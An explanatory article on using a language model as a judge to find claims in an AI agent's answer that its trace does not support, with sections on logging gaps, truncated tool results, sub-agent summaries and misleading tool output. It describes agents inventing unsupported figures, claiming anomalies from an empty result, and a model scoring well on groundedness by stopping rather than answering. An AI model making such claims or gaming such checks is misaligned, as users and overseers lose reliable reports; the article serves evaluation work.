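# Using a language model as a judge to find claims in an agent's answer that its conversation history does not support

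## What an agent's record contains and what a judge does with it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools (a database lookup, a web search, a script), reads the text they return, and then either calls more tools or writes an answer. The answer usually contains several factual statements, some of which may have no basis in anything the agent read. One way to find those statements is to give the answer and the stored record of the run to a second language model, called a *judge*, which compares the two. The general practice of grading AI output with a language model is called *LLM-as-a-judge* (LLM stands for large language model).

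### The agent loop

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes the support agents of the digital bank Nubank, uses the word only for systems in which the model decides what to do next. It calls a system a workflow if a developer has fixed the order of the steps in advance. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

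Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the model only requests tool calls and the application around it runs them. The developer supplies a description of each tool, with its name and the inputs it takes. When the model needs a tool, it outputs a structured request containing the name and the arguments. The application's code then does the work, such as querying a database, and returns text called the *tool result*. The application adds this text to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces output with no tool request, which is normally the answer.

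Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a user asking an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, reruns the tests, and writes a one-line reply that the bug is fixed. This takes four turns, three of them with tool calls. Harder tasks can take dozens of calls.

A tool result can be much shorter than what the tool read. The model receives only the tool's description and the returned text, not a record of the steps in between. Developers often shorten results on purpose. Raw responses from a bank's internal systems can contain dozens of fields, so the Nubank tools return only the ones the model needs. The other fields take up space, and Gupta and colleagues found that they raise the risk of the model using irrelevant information. Nubank also combines some chains of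 lookups into one composite tool. The code might query both the parcel carrier and the order system, but the agent gets a single result.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a newer technique that widens the gap further. The model writes a script that calls the tools, and only the script's final output goes back to the model. In the document's example, the task is to check 20 employees' spending against their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model would make 20 separate lookups and take in thousands of expense lines. The script does all 20 lookups and returns only the employees who went over budget, which reduces hundreds of kilobytes to a few lines.

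### What the agent can read when it answers

The *context window* is the text the model can read when it writes. Over a session, it accumulates the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's messages, the model's earlier output, its tool requests, and the results of those requests. It does not include data that a tool read but did not return.

When a session approaches the limit of the context window, Anthropic's software for building agents replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit details from early in the conversation. Details can also be lost when an agent hands a subtask to a second agent, which works in its own context window and returns only its final response. According to Anthropic, such a sub-agent might go through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. An agent answering a question at the end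 of a long task may therefore be working from summaries of text that it, or another agent, once read in full.

### The trace

A *trace* is the stored record of an agent's run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for the complete record, including the model's reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the trace from the *outcome*, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

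Real traces are often less complete than that definition. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a common format for recording what AI applications do. It recommends logging the name of each tool the agent calls, but the arguments and the result are opt-in fields. By default, software that follows the convention also leaves out the instructions, the user's messages and the model's output, because such text is bulky and often sensitive. It may also truncate long messages. If a team never changes the defaults, its traces will show, for example, that an order lookup ran at a certain time but not what it returned, so a judge can't use them to check the agent's answer.

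Nubank's audit trail is much fuller. Gupta and colleagues report that it holds the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every tool call. However, it masks sensitive fields. If a judge worked from a masked copy, it might not see a balance or an address that the agent had read, and a supported statement about it would then look made up.

A trace can also hold more than the agent read. Under Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the application returns the database rows to the waiting script in the conversation's message history, but Anthropic does not load those rows into the model's context window. A developer who passes that whole saved history to a judge includes text that the agent never received. Similarly, when a session is summarised, the archive may keep the original messages even though the agent wrote from the summary. Anyone who assembles a judge's input therefore has to know which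 parts of the trace reached the agent, which depends on the software.

Checking *after the run* happens once the agent has stopped and its answer is complete. The judge leaves the answer unchanged. Developers can use its verdicts to investigate failures or compare one version of the agent with the next. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes running a grader over many stored traces to benchmark changes and catch regressions. Because a stored trace doesn't change, a team can also give the same run to two judges, or to a judge and a person, and see where they disagree.

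### What a judge is, and why people use one

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, give the basic definition. A judge with fixed evidence is a function

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the thing under evaluation, $C$ is the material supplied along with it, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Here $x$ is the agent's answer and $C$ is the trace plus the judge's instructions. Apart from $C$, the judge has only what it learned in training. Most of the survey concerns more active judges, which call tools and gather evidence of their own before they decide. A judge with fixed evidence cannot open the database to look something up.

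A *claim* is one statement in the answer that a reader could check on its own. It is *supported* if the text the agent received states it or it follows from that text. Some tools use the terms "grounded" or "faithful" for the same thing. A *hallucination* here is a claim that the agent's history does not support, even if the claim is true.

Arize's *Hallucination* documents a judge that takes a readable transcript of everything the agent had before it responded, along with the response itself. Every entry in the transcript needs a label for its source, because the judge counts user messages and tool results as evidence but not the agent's own earlier statements. Otherwise, a figure the agent invented in one message would count as evidence when the agent repeated it in the next. The judge returns "grounded" or "hallucinated", with a written explanation.

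The judge in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also reads the conversation history and the tool calls, but it rates the latest response on a five-step scale from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes". By default, a response passes if it scores 0.5, the middle step, or higher. That step is for responses that mix supported and unsupported material. In the documentation's example, an agent correctly reports a search result that calls Python a programming language, then adds that Python is the fastest one. This response scores 0.5, so it passes. A single grade for a whole answer can hide the unsupported sentence a developer wants to find, which is a good reason to ask about claims one at a time.

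One reason to use a language model as the judge is that agents answer in free text. A *code check*, a program that tests a claim by fixed rules and gives the same verdict every time, is fast and cheap, but Anthropic warns that such checks are brittle when a valid answer does not match the expected pattern. Older automatic metrics score a text by its word overlap with a reference text, but Gupta and colleagues note that these scores track human judgment only weakly in open-ended, multi-turn dialogue.

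Often there is no reference text to check an answer against. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes agents at Meta that answer customers on behalf of many businesses. A promise of delivery in three days can be correct for one shop and a hallucination for another, because shops have different policies, so no single reference text can cover them all. A judge can still work without one if someone gives it the facts that apply to the case.

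The last reason to use a judge is the number of traces to check. A person can check an answer against its trace, and Anthropic recommends that teams keep reading a sample of traces every week, but it also says that this takes a lot of time and doesn't scale. Nubank, for example, has more than 100 million customers. A judge can apply the same instructions to as many traces as a company is willing to pay for.

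In practice, teams mostly use judges alongside human review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed practitioners and found that 74% relied on human checking, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used rule-based methods. The teams interviewed about their judges all paired them with human review. Some had the judge attach a confidence score to each response, sent the low-confidence cases to experts, and had people check a random sample of the rest.

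Any such checker, whether a model, a program or a person, can miss unsupported answers or claims and can flag supported ones. Its *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of unsupported answers or claims that it flags. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of supported ones that it flags, and its *specificity* is one minus that rate.

### An example: order 1182

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's support agent about order 1182. The agent looks up the order, then runs a script that goes through the customer's rows in the shop's orders table. The trace stores the request and result of each of these two tool calls.

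| Tool | What the tool read | What it returned to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | The entry for order 1182 | Order number 1182, total $84.50, status "shipped" |
| Script | The customer's 14 rows in the orders table | "done, 14 rows read" |

The agent then tells the customer that the $84.50 order shipped on 5 March and will arrive by Friday, and that it is one of 14 orders worth $1,210 in all. This answer contains five claims:

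1. The order came to $84.50.
2. It shipped on 5 March.
3. It will arrive by Friday.
4. It is one of 14 orders.
5. Those orders are worth $1,210 in all.

The shop's database gives 5 March as the shipping date for order 1182. It also contains the amounts of all 14 orders, which add up to $1,310. The script printed neither the date nor the sum, so neither entered the agent's context window.

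## The difference between a supported claim and a true one

A judge has access only to the trace, so it can check whether the trace supports a claim but not whether the claim is true. The trace may support a false claim or fail to support a true one.

### What "supported" means

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a claim $s$ attributable to a source $P$ if an ordinary reader would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to $P$, $s$". For an agent, $P$ is the evidence in its context window when it wrote the answer, such as the tool results and the user's messages. "According to the tool results, order 1182 came to $84.50" passes this test. "According to the tool results, order 1182 shipped on 5 March" fails because the lookup returned the status "shipped" but no date.

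The test needs a complete statement, and "He was 25 years old" can't be checked on its own. In Rashkin and colleagues' example, a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, the statement to compare with the source is that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source doesn't have to contain the number 25, because it gives his date of birth and the album's release date, and a reader can work out his age from those. A claim also needs a time, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is false in one year and true in another.

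Whether the source itself is right plays no part in the test. Rashkin and colleagues leave that to a separate assessment of source quality.

### The four combinations

The answer about order 1182 contains three of the four possible combinations of truth and support, and a small change to the story would produce the fourth.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The order came to $84.50. | It shipped on 5 March. |
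| **False** | The order came to $84.50, if the shop really charged $94.50 and its system holds the wrong total. | The 14 orders are worth $1,210 in all. |

In the bottom left cell, the agent has reported its evidence correctly and the order system is at fault. A judge will pass the claim, and should, because the evidence supports it. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, includes a real example in which a tool gave a wrong answer based on real text. The tool cited a court decision that was still good law, but relied on that decision's description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overturned.

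The claim that the parcel will arrive by Friday can't be placed in the table yet, because nobody can know on the day of the answer whether it is true. A judge can still find it unsupported, since nothing the agent read gives an arrival date.

### True facts that no tool returned

An agent can state a true fact that its conversation history doesn't contain, because the model learned it in training. *Hallucination-Free?* compares this to a closed-book exam. A model with no database, asked when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, answers from what it learned in training. For an obscure case, it may give a plausible but wrong year. A system with a lookup finds the case record and reads the year there. Both may answer "1954", and the user can't tell from the answer which one looked it up, but the trace shows whether a lookup took place.

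Agents with tools still make claims that their tool results don't support. In an example from the Strands Agents documentation, a user asks what the search results said about Python. The agent replies that Guido van Rossum created Python in 1991 and that it is the most popular language, but neither claim was in the results. The response scores 0.25 out of 1 and fails, even though the date is a standard fact about Python.

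A model that has not read a fact in its conversation history may still state it correctly, either by recalling it from training or by guessing. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that nearly three in ten correct answers came before the model had received the evidence for them. Some of these may have been good guesses. The 5 March date was almost certainly a guess, since a private shipping record is unlikely to be in any model's training data.

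### Definitions in use

Published work uses "hallucination" for several of the combinations in the table. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that every definition rests on three choices, often unstated: what counts as the truth (the "reference world"), which part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call the answer a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct.

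One definition of hallucination covers only claims that the reference world makes false. A claim that the reference can't settle is "unknown". If the reference is the set of tool results, and they don't settle whether "shipped on 5 March" is true, that claim is unknown. A judge that checks for support therefore needs a further rule that unknown claims fail.

Three studies of agents make these choices differently:

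- Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, label a run hallucinated if its final answer differs from the known correct answer. Support plays no part in the label.
- Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, present a framework called TRACE, which flags a step if the agent's reasoning there does not follow from the evidence collected so far. They count the use of internal knowledge as hallucination even when it is correct, because they want to know whether the agent can choose and use the right tool.
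- Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, study agents that monitor industrial equipment. The judge for their dataset, Trajel, flags a statement that is not grounded in the input *or* that contradicts known system information. Fabricated or inconsistent reasoning counts as well. The judge also receives the expected answer, so it can catch a false claim that the agent copied faithfully from its evidence.

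Even two metrics with the same name can give different results. The evaluation toolkits Ragas and DeepEval both define "faithfulness" as the share of an answer's claims that pass a check against the retrieved text. In Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a claim passes if a reader could infer it from that text. In DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, a claim passes if it does not contradict the text, so claims the text does not address also pass. The FAQ on the same DeepEval page says that a true claim absent from the text counts as unfaithful, but this requires an optional penalty for ambiguous claims, which is off by default.

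*Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, by the developer eyanpen, describes this problem in a system that had retrieved only tables of contents and then written a detailed technical answer. The judge found no relevant information for any of the answer's 20 claims, but the answer scored a perfect 1.00. With the penalty on, the same verdicts give 0.00. This is one developer's report, but the result follows from the documented rule.

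Suppose a customer asks when order 1182 shipped, and the correct date is 5 March. If the agent sees only the status "shipped" and answers "5 March", its claim is true, but the conversation history does not support it. If the lookup returns 3 March by mistake and the agent repeats that date, the claim is supported but false.

| Definition | "5 March": true, but no tool returned it | "3 March": false, but the tool returned it |
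|---|---|---|
| AgentHallu | Not hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| TRACE, from Kim and colleagues | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Trajel, from Badave and colleagues | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Ragas | Fails | Passes |
| DeepEval, default settings | Passes | Passes |

Rates computed under these definitions can't be compared, and they can even rank two agents in opposite orders. Here are two invented agents with 100 answers each, where every answer makes one claim:

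| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | 60 | 80 |
| False and supported | 5 | 14 |
| True and unsupported | 25 | 2 |
| False and unsupported | 10 | 4 |
| **Rate if hallucination means false** | 15% | 18% |
| **Rate if it means unsupported** | 35% | 6% |
| **Rate if it means either** | 40% | 20% |

Agent A looks slightly better on the first definition and far worse on the other two. Published figures can also look alike by coincidence. About 64% of the runs in AgentHallu are hallucinated, and human reviewers found hallucinations in 68% of Trajel's. AgentHallu's figure counts runs with wrong answers, after the researchers removed the runs on which four AI judges all agreed. Trajel's counts runs with at least one ungrounded, contradictory or otherwise faulty step, so neither figure is much help in estimating the other.

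### Is a true but unsupported claim a failure?

Some evaluators answer yes without hesitation. A comment in the code of a benchmark from DataRobot, a company that sells AI software, says that a correct answer absent from the supplied text is "intentionally scored as a hallucination". That benchmark first tells the agent to use only the supplied text and to say so if the text lacks the answer, so an agent that falls back on memory has also broken an instruction. Most agents have no such instruction, and for them the case needs an argument. It has three premises:

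1. A user who gets a specific fact from an agent with tools believes that the agent looked it up.
2. If the agent did not look it up, it was right by luck, and the same behaviour will produce false statements in other cases.
3. Facts change, and a model's memory stops at its training data. A remembered price or policy may have been right once and be wrong now.

If all three hold, the user trusts the claim more than its origin justifies, and the developer has a fault to fix even though this answer was right.

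The first premise is easiest to defend where the answer names a source. *Hallucination-Free?* gives the example of a true statement, that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. If an answer cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for this statement, the study classes it as hallucinated because the answer falsely asserts that the case supports it. If the answer cites nothing, the study classes it as merely incomplete. The premise also holds in the order example, even though the agent cites nothing, because a customer who asks a shop's own support agent about an order has good reason to think that a shipping date came from the shop's records.

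A run from Badave and colleagues illustrates the second. A user asked whether a cooling unit, Chiller 6, had shown anomalies in a given week. The detection tool returned an empty result, but the agent answered that it had found anomalies. If the chiller really had shown anomalies that week, the answer would have been true, but the agent might well have given the same answer for a healthy chiller, because it had no result to go on. An evaluator who looks only at final answers would count the run as a success. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for legal agents, reports a separate rate for right answers with wrong reasons to catch similar cases.

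The premise is weaker for recall than for guessing, though. A model that knows the capital of France will get it right every time, and not by luck. This supports the main objection, that common knowledge needs no source. Nobody assumes that an agent looked up the capital of France, and the fact is not about to change, so the first and third premises fail as well. A judge that flags such statements makes the serious cases harder to find among the trivial ones. The sample test questions for the Strands Agents judge are "What is the capital of France?" and "What color is the ocean?", put to an agent with no tools. Even a correct answer would fail if the judge applied the requirement of grounding in the conversation history literally.

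Readers may also want information that the source does not support. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, has a separate label, "benign", for such content when world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so that a reader finds it acceptable or welcome.

The usual solution is to keep the strict rule and write an exemption into the judge's instructions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses a limited exemption. Its judge looks for information that is missing from the passages or "cannot be easily inferred from them via common sense knowledge". This lets an answer combine the passages with ordinary background knowledge, but it does not clearly cover a general fact that doesn't draw on the passages, such as the capital of France in an answer about something else. A developer who wants to allow such facts has to say so in the instructions.

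The three premises suggest that an exemption is safe for facts that are widely known, stable, and not about the particular customer, order or document, which rules out the shipping date. The exemption also has to depend on the user's question. "Guido van Rossum created Python in 1991" is harmless in reply to "What is Python?", but in the Python example the user had asked what the search results said, so the reply misreports them.

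Exempting common knowledge also has a drawback, because the judge has only its own training to decide whether an unsupported statement is true. If the agent and the judge share a misconception, the judge will exempt it. *FaithBench* had to add a "questionable" label for cases where the classification depends on whom you ask. For an agent that answers from private records, a narrow exemption seems best, since few of the claims that matter there are common knowledge.

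### Answers that contain no claims

Every definition based on support has a loophole. An answer that makes no claims, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", passes because it contains no unsupported claims. If the score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, this answer's score is zero divided by zero, and the developer has to choose a value for it.

Kim and colleagues saw this effect in Mistral-7B, a small model that averaged 0.999 out of 1 on their hallucination score, where higher is better, but had an overall accuracy of 1.5%. It hardly ever said anything unsupported because it stopped whenever it judged that it couldn't continue. A milder version affects agents that do answer, since those that say less have fewer chances to make unsupported claims. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which compares memory systems for agents,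 found that some of the improvement in groundedness went along with differences in how wordy the answers were.

One remedy is a second check for whether the response answers the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) has its judge models mark evasive responses "ineligible" and then counts those as inaccurate, however well grounded they are. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents' long-term memory, puts the remedy into the formula:

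$$\text{grounded accuracy} = \frac{\text{answers that are both correct and grounded}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

Needless refusals earn nothing and stay in the denominator, so an agent can't raise its score by staying silent.

Some refusals are justified. When the lookup returns "shipped" and no date, the agent's best answer is that the order has shipped but it can't see when. Badave and colleagues instruct their judge not to count a correctly reported limitation as a hallucination. Similarly, the annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, treated a wrong answer that admitted uncertainty as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination. A check for helpfulness also needs to accept correctly reported limitations, or it will penalise the agent for declining to invent a date.

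## Facts in the database that the agent never saw

The agent's claim that order 1182 shipped on 5 March matched a row that the script had read but never printed. To assess such a claim, a developer has to distinguish five sets of information.

| Body of information | In the order 1182 example |
|---|---|
| The database | Every customer's orders, with amounts and shipping dates |
| What the script read | This customer's 14 rows, including the 5 March date and the 14 amounts |
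| What the script returned | "done, 14 rows read" |
| What was in the context window when the agent answered | That line, the order lookup's result, the customer's message and the developer's instructions |
| What the judge receives | Whatever the logging software stored and the developer passed on |

The text the judge receives may differ from what was in the agent's context window. The judge flags sound claims if the text supporting them is missing from its copy, and passes claims the agent had no basis for if its copy includes supporting text the agent never saw. Even when the two texts are identical, the judge will pass a false claim based on tool text that misdescribed what the tool did.

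### Scripts that print a summary

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools) describes a script that fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and shows the agent five of them. The software can also replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before any text reaches the model, then restore them when a script sends the data to another tool. This lets the agent move a customer's email address from a spreadsheet into a sales database without seeing it.

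A judge that receives only the printed output will rightly flag claims about the other 9,995 rows, but it may miss those claims if it also receives the rows. Under programmatic tool calling, the saved message history includes data that went to the script and not to the model. Each tool request in that history has a `caller` field, which Anthropic uses to record whether the request came directly from the model or from a script. A developer can use this field to remove the results of the script's requests before sending the history to the judge.

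In Anthropic's worked example, a script sorts a company's customers by revenue and prints the top five. The agent then states that the five generated $167,500 in total. The script never printed that total, but the claim is supported because the five printed figures add up to it. If the agent had also stated the sixth customer's revenue, that claim would have been unsupported. A judge with the unfiltered history could find the sixth customer's row and pass the claim if the figure happened to match.

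### Results the software cuts short

The *harness* is the code that runs an agent's tools and assembles its context window, and it often shortens long tool results. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this in their own agent, which diagnoses faults from detailed recordings of a computer system's activity. Across 720 runs, the harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, even though the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window.

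The harness kept the start of each long result and deleted the rest. The fields always came in the same order, so it repeatedly deleted the same ones. Among the results it cut, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. In a recording from a real deployment, the result was 33,370 characters long and the limit was 6,000. The harness deleted all 128 records in the list that held the evidence of the fault.

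The agent never saw those 128 records, so a judge should flag any claim about them. It will do so if the log holds the shortened result, but it can pass the claim if the log holds the full one. Sehgal and colleagues stored both versions of every call's result, so they could compare them. A typical log holds only the delivered text, so a reader can't tell from it that records were removed.

Cutting a tool result doesn't always produce a bad answer. In a controlled experiment, the agent named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68 with the cut. The culprit was a busy process that also appeared in other results. On the real deployment, where the culprit was harder to spot, the agent succeeded in 3 of 6 runs with intact results and 0 of 5 with cut ones. The samples are small, and the researchers leave open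 how much of their agent's inaccuracy the cuts explain. Because the basis for a claim may be in a tool result other than the obvious one, a judge needs all of them.

A visible notice that a tool result was truncated helps the agent. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, found truncation notices in 518 of 56,164 tool results. When the notice suggested how to narrow the query, the agent narrowed it in the next step 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% after a notice with no suggestion. A notice also helps the judge, because it is evidence that a list was incomplete.

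Some harnesses avoid truncating a long result by saving it to a file that the agent can open. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* with a chemistry simulator that writes its results to a long report. When GPT-5.2 received a table of contents in place of the report, it left the report unopened in 60% of runs. It usually read a smaller file that it had asked the simulator to write.

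The study splits each run into three steps: whether the agent computed the right value, whether it saw that value, and whether it answered with it. If $p$ is the share of runs that computed the value, $s$ the share of those that saw it, and $c$ the share of those that answered correctly, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p \cdot s \cdot c + u,$$

where $u$ is the share of runs with a correct answer but without the value in view. Zhang and colleagues call the answers in $u$ unsupported and attribute them to guessing or to picking the nearest multiple-choice option. A judge that treats a saved file as something the agent read will pass any of them whose value appears in a file the agent never opened. It should count only the parts that the agent opened, which the trace shows as read requests.

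### Text that leaves the context window

In long sessions, an agent may read a fact and later lose it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders once the conversation passes a set length. Anthropic's servers do the clearing, and the developer's application keeps the full history. The session summaries described earlier, which Anthropic's *Compaction* documents, remove more. *Facts as First Class Objects* argues that the first details such summaries lose are specific numbers and exceptions, which a judge most needs to check.

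Suppose the agent reads that an order came to $84.50, the harness replaces that result with a summary that omits the total, and the agent later states a total anyway. A judge with the full history will catch a wrong figure but pass a correct guess. A judge with only the summary will flag any guess, but if the summary instead gives the total incorrectly as $48.50, the judge will pass that figure when the agent repeats it. It is better to give the judge the full history and mark which results had left the context window, so that it can catch both the guess and the repeated error.

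Agents sometimes notice that part of their history has been removed. In a run from *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, an agent had to compare drug trials across 47 papers. The harness removed the early findings to make room. The agent noted that they were missing and kept fetching them again until the run stopped at turn 71. If it had filled the gaps with plausible numbers instead, a judge with the full history would have flagged only the numbers that were wrong.

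With some products, nobody can read what the agent was working from. OpenAI compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item that its documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The documentation also suggests dropping older items from later requests to save time. If the application keeps no other copy, the judge will flag sound claims about anything the agent learned before the compression. A developer who wants to check such runs has to archive the original messages.

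### Digests from sub-agents

When a sub-agent does the reading, the lead agent receives only the sub-agent's summary. A judge given the lead agent's trace will treat that summary as a tool result, so it will accept a figure the sub-agent made up. This is technically correct under the definition, since the lead agent did receive the figure. Finding the error requires separately checking the summary against the sub-agent's own trace.

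Merging all the traces into one file creates the opposite problem, because the judge can then find facts that a sub-agent read but never passed on to the lead agent. In one set of runs by Sehgal and colleagues, 98 of 554 sub-agents passed on nothing, and the lead agent could not tell this from a search that found nothing. If the lead agent then reports that there were no other faults, a judge should flag the claim, because receiving nothing from a sub-agent does not show that it looked for them.

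A lead agent can also fail to pass on details that its sub-agents need. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, found this in 29 of 292 builds. In one, the sub-agent writing the code never learned that the input field was called "file_data". It tried three other names, so the finished program never received the contract it was supposed to review. A judge checking the sub-agent's work against the lead agent's trace would find the right name there and could wrongly conclude that the sub-agent had known it.

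### Logs that drop long outputs

Logging software can also lose text that the agent did read. OpenTelemetry warns that messages may exceed the size limits of the systems that store traces. One of the seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues surveyed shortens only its tracing data, so the judge may get only part of a result that the agent read in full. The judge then flags supported claims as unsupported, mostly in runs with long tool results.

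For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the trace. This keeps the text intact, but the developer has to fetch it before calling the judge, because the reference alone doesn't support any claim in the answer.

### Did the agent guess the date?

The next table applies this to the five claims about order 1182. It assumes the judge makes no reading mistakes, so every wrong verdict comes from the judge's input.

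| Claim | Judge has exactly what the agent received | Judge has a log without tool results | Judge also has the rows the script read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order came to $84.50 | Pass | Flag (wrong) | Pass |
| It shipped on 5 March | Flag | Flag | Pass (wrong) |
| It will arrive by Friday | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| It is one of 14 orders | Pass | Flag (wrong) | Pass |
| Those orders are worth $1,210 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

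In the invented example, the log is complete and the agent guessed the date. In practice, a developer would see a correct date with no source and couldn't tell whether the agent guessed it or the log was incomplete.

A correct date should make them more suspicious of the log. Suppose they start out thinking that there is a 5% chance the log is missing the relevant text, and that a guessed shipping date is right one time in ten. The odds that the log is complete start at 95 to 5. An agent that saw the date would almost always get it right, so a correct date lowers those odds to about 9.5 to 5, and the chance of an incomplete log rises to about 34%. If a second run with the same logging setup also produces a correct date with no source, the chance rises to about 84%. This calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to state a date whether or not it has seen one. An agent that has seen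 a date is probably more likely to mention one, which makes an incomplete log even more likely.

With many runs, the developer can collect all the dates that have no source and compare them with the database. The agent is guessing if about one in ten is right, while the log is missing text if nearly all are right.

For a single run, there are four more direct checks:

- Read the script. The trace stores it as part of the tool request, and if its only print statement outputs the number of rows, the date didn't come from there. The order lookup's code will show whether that tool can return a date.
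- Search everything else in the context window, in every format the date might take. The customer may have quoted a dispatch email, for example. Zhang and colleagues automated this kind of search for numbers, and their labels matched a manual reading in 52 of 58 runs. A number can also match by coincidence, on a line about something else.
- Compare token counts. OpenTelemetry recommends recording how many tokens went into each model call, separately from the text, so the count may survive when the text doesn't. Suppose the call that requested the script had 1,900 input tokens and 120 output tokens. If the next call had 2,030 input tokens, about 10 are left for the script's result, which fits "done, 14 rows read". If it had 2,700, the log is probably missing several hundred tokens. The comparison fails if the harness removed older text between the two calls.
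- Run the agent again from the logged context, several times. If it gives a variety of dates, guessing is a good explanation. If it keeps replying that it can't see the date, the original run probably had more to go on.

Re-running the lookup shows whether the date is right, but not whether the agent saw it. The wrong total is weak evidence that the log is complete, because an agent that had seen the 14 amounts would more likely have written $1,310. But the agent could also have seen the amounts and copied or added them incorrectly.

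### When the tool's output is misleading

A complete log doesn't help if the tool's text is misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies this problem in a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses for a digitised archive of 17,807 historical documents. For 1920, the database held 4,772 matching documents. The search tool fetched at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". Nothing told the agent that there were more, and a judge comparing its answer with that output could not know either.

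The same thing could happen with order 1182. If the customer had 40 orders and the script's query stopped after 14, the script would still print "done, 14 rows read". The agent would report 14 orders, and the judge would pass the claim.

Jeffries found four kinds of defect in the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the agent, and built ten test cases for each. Every case had two text versions of the same tool result, one with the original kind of omission and one that stated the missing details. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered each version five times, for 1,200 agent runs in total. The agents' error rates below come from the 32 cases that Jeffries had not used to refine the grading.

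To test judges, Jeffries wrote one false answer for each of the 40 cases. For the 1920 search, the false answer said that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from that year. Three judges assessed each false answer twice, once with each version of the tool output, giving 240 verdicts. The answer stayed the same, so any consistent change in the verdict had to come from the tool's wording.

| Defect | Agents' answers with a false or unsupported claim: incomplete wording | Complete wording | False answers the judges accepted: incomplete wording | Complete wording |
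|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool searched only the first million characters but reported searching the full text | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The tool returned a capped list without the total | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The tool gave an estimated page number as if it were exact | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The tool gave an identifier without stating what it identified | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

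Across the first three defects, the judges accepted 90 of 90 false answers under the incomplete wording and 0 of 90 under the complete wording. They also accepted 92% to 95% of the false or unsupported answers that agents had actually written under the incomplete wording for those defects.

In some of these cases, the judges were right to accept the claim as supported. If a tool reports that it searched the full text and found nothing, the claim that the term is absent is supported but false. The 1920 case is more debatable, because "Found 20 document(s)" doesn't explicitly rule out others. A strict judge could have objected to the word "exactly", but none did.

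Jeffries tested whether the judges were unable to recognise the errors or lacked the facts, using 46 false answers that agents had written for the search-limit and capped-list cases. Two judges assessed each answer under every combination of two questions and two sets of evidence. The table gives the number of acceptances out of 92 verdicts for each combination.

| Question to the judge | Tool output only | Tool output plus the missing facts |
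|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 | 56 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 | 0 |

Changing the question made no useful difference when the judges lacked the missing facts. When they had the facts but were asked the original question, they still accepted 56, which is defensible because the agent's answer matched the output it had received. They rejected every false answer only when they had the facts and were asked whether the answer was correct, so a developer can't fix this problem by rewording the judge's instructions alone.

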